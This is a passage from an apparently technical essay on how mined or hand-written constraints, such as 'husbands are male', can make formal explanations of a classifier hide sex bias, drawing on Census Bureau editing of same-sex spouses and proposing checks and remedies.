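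Even when the training rows include a female husband, the miner can add a condition that she fails. If she works low hours, "husbands with high hours are male" has no exceptions, and {Relationship, Hours} needs no other features. Mined rules may also contain "not", so the miner can exclude female husbands whose education differs from hers, and likewise for occupation and the other features. With all these rules in φ, a female husband counts as possible only if she matches the recorded woman on every other feature.

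Others write such rules by hand. *CuTS* (2023), which presents a tool for generating customized synthetic tables, includes "wife implies female" in one of its example constraints for the Adult data. In *Repurposing Image Diffusion Models for Adversarial Synthetic Structured Data*, Arthur and Schwartz (2026) count female husbands in synthetic census rows as logic errors.

Platzer and Krchova generate 100,000 synthetic records from their original 2,000. Without explicit rules, about 0.06% of the synthetic records break the husband-and-wife rule. They then set the probability of such records to zero, and argue that people who use the resulting data can be much more confident that the rule is valid. But a rule-mining algorithm would find no exceptions in that data, however many the population contained, because Platzer and Krchova had excluded them.

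### Exceptions that the census office edited out

Real survey data may also have been edited to fit this rule. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) reports that the Adult records can be linked to the 1994 Current Population Survey. Until 2010, the policy for this survey was to change reported same-sex spouses to opposite-sex spouses, according to a timeline in the U.S. Census Bureau's *The Evolution of Data Collection for Same-Sex Married Couple Households*. *The Measurement of Same Sex Unmarried Partner Couples* (2024) reports that in the 1990 census, the Bureau treated a same-sex "husband/wife" as a logical contradiction and usually changed that person's recorded sex.

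Fields and Clark, both Census Bureau staff, give a somewhat different account in *Unbinding the Ties* (1999). By then, they write, the usual edit recoded the spouse as an unmarried partner, and only about 1% of cases involved a change of sex. Under either practice, the edited data would contain no same-sex spouses.

Fields and Clark could see the answers before the edit, from a rehearsal for the 2000 census held in Sacramento and part of South Carolina. Of 159,513 couples who reported being married, 1,209 were the same sex, or about 1 in 130. The public files contain only edited answers. Someone who mined them for rules could find "spouses differ in sex" with no exceptions among millions of couples.

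Some of the 1,209 were probably errors. Walker, Kreider and Taylor (2022), in *Implementation of the Revised Relationship to Householder Item*, compared recorded sex with first names in another large survey, the American Community Survey. In the 2013 data, 44% of the couples recorded as same-sex and married had at least one partner whose name conflicted with the recorded sex. Opposite-sex couples are so much more numerous that misreports by a very small share of them are enough to produce this rate.

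The rule "spouses differ in sex" differs from "husbands are male". A woman married to a woman would probably call herself a wife, so she would be recorded as a husband only if, say, a program filled in the relationship from her partner's answer. But a loan form may well include a question about the spouse's sex. Suppose the toy classifier receives that feature instead of Relationship, and φ contains the rule "if the spouse is female, the applicant is male". Then {Spouse's sex, Hours} is an explanation of v's prediction, and it implies a high income for anyone who has a wife and works long hours.

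That explanation would have held for every record in the old files. The U.S. Census Bureau's *For First Time, Same-Sex Couples In Current Population Survey Tables* reports 543,000 same-sex married households and 61.4 million opposite-sex ones. About 1 married couple in 114 breaks the rule. The classifier predicts a low income for a woman who has a wife and works long hours, and the explanation is false for her.

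### Rules that exclude too much

A rule can also exclude people who were never rare. The full *CuTS* constraint mentioned above is "widowed or wife implies female". It illustrates what the tool can enforce, and a synthetic table without widowers may suit some purpose. Used as φ, however, it would exclude every widower. If the toy classifier also received marital status, {Status = widowed} would then be enough to explain a widow's low-income prediction, even though the classifier predicts a high income for every widower who works long hours.

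Rules from different sources may contradict each other. Suppose one bank branch codes men as 1 and women as 2, another does the reverse, and someone merges the rules mined from both. The rules "husband implies code 1" and "husband implies code 2" together exclude every husband. {Relationship} alone then passes as an explanation of v's high-income prediction, and it would also pass as an explanation of a low-income prediction. The constraint φ still admits people with other relationships, so testing whether it is satisfiable would not reveal the problem.

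In the worst case, nobody satisfies φ. If one set of rules requires everyone to be married and another requires everyone to be single, the solver can never find a counterexample, so the deletion loop frees every feature and returns the empty set as the explanation of every decision. Cooper and Amgoud rule this out by assuming that all the constraints can hold together. Rules mined from a single dataset meet that assumption if they have no exceptions in it, since every row satisfies them all.

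Engineers who verify computer hardware met the same problem much earlier. They prove properties such as "every request receives a reply" under assumptions about the signals a chip will receive. If the assumptions accidentally rule out every request, the property holds whatever the chip does. Beer and colleagues, and later Kupferman and Vardi, developed automatic checks for such vacuous proofs. These checks replace part of the property and test whether the proof still succeeds. For example, if the solver can also prove "every request receives a reply and no reply", no request ever occurs. The equivalent check for an explanation is to look for any possible input that matches it, using the same extra query as with a detector.

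### What the remedies catch

Checking that v satisfies φ before explaining it, as with mined rules, also guards against contradictory rules. In the merged-branch example, v fails the check because φ excludes all husbands.

Checking v does not expose the false rule that husbands are male, because v is a man. A further query for a possible input other than v that matches the explanation would at least raise suspicion. {Sex, Hours} also matches the man with long hours whose relationship is "other", while {Relationship, Hours} matches only v. A guarantee that covers only v reveals little, because the classifier's output for v is already known.

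Testing the rules on held-out data, individually and together, catches more, but it can miss rare exceptions. A random fifth of the Adult data contains none of the four exceptions about 41% of the time. Even if all 9,768 rows in that fifth satisfied the rule, the 95% upper limit on the rate of exceptions would be about 1 in 3,300.

If editing removed the exceptions from a survey before the data was split, a larger test set would not help, because the held-out rows went through the same edits as the training rows. Unedited answers from the people the classifier will serve make the test more informative.

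Another remedy is to publish the explanation with and without φ. In the toy example, the user would see {Relationship, Hours} beside {Sex, Hours}, and the auditor would see that the decision passes the bias test only under the rule. If a second explanation takes too long to compute, one query can test the constrained explanation without φ. Here the solver returns the female husband with high hours, so the user learns that the classifier predicts a high income for husbands with long hours unless the husband is recorded as female. When there are too many exceptions to list, the algorithm that reports the rules an explanation used gives a shorter warning.

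It can also help to find an unconstrained explanation first and then run the deletion loop under φ on its features only, as in Gorji and Rubin's proof that constraints never lengthen the shortest explanation. Starting from {Sex, Hours}, the loop can never reach {Relationship, Hours}. An unconstrained explanation contains no feature that the classifier ignores, so the shortened one cannot either.

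This does not settle the question of bias. If the classifier required a person to be male, be a husband and work long hours, the unconstrained explanation would contain all three features. The rule would remove Sex from it, so an auditor would still need the verdict without φ.

These remedies apply before anyone relies on the explanation, so they cannot reveal that a rule has since become false. To detect that, the bank has to check φ on each new application, which takes almost no computation when φ is a list of rules. How soon this reveals a false rule depends on how often people break it. If 1 couple in 114 breaks "spouses differ in sex", 500 couples have about a 99% chance of including an exception. At the rate in the Adult data, about 1 record in 12,000, a 95% chance would require about 37,000 records.

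The bank must then decide what to do with an application that breaks a rule. It could alter the record, as the census office used to, for example by changing a female husband's sex to male. The explanation would be true of the altered record, but the classifier's prediction would not be about the actual applicant.

Asking the applicant is better. Since 2019, the Census Bureau has asked people whose answers conflict on the electronic form of the American Community Survey to confirm their partner's sex, then their own, and then the relationship, though they can skip these questions. Walker and colleagues report that the share of same-sex married couples with a conflicting first name fell from 19.2% in 2018 to 3.2% in 2019. The form's answer categories and the editing process also changed in 2019, so the questions may account for only part of the fall. The Bureau still edited many of the remaining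 cases, changing the sex of about 331,000 adults and the relationship of about 226,000.

Finally, the bank could send every application that breaks φ to a member of staff. The rule would then hold for every input the classifier decides, and {Relationship, Hours} would be a sufficient explanation across those inputs. But a male husband with long hours would get an immediate prediction, while a female husband would have to wait for staff review. If an auditor counts "sent to staff" as a third class and explains the whole process without a constraint, {Relationship, Hours} is no longer sufficient. The only explanation is again {Sex, Hours}, and the decision is biased.
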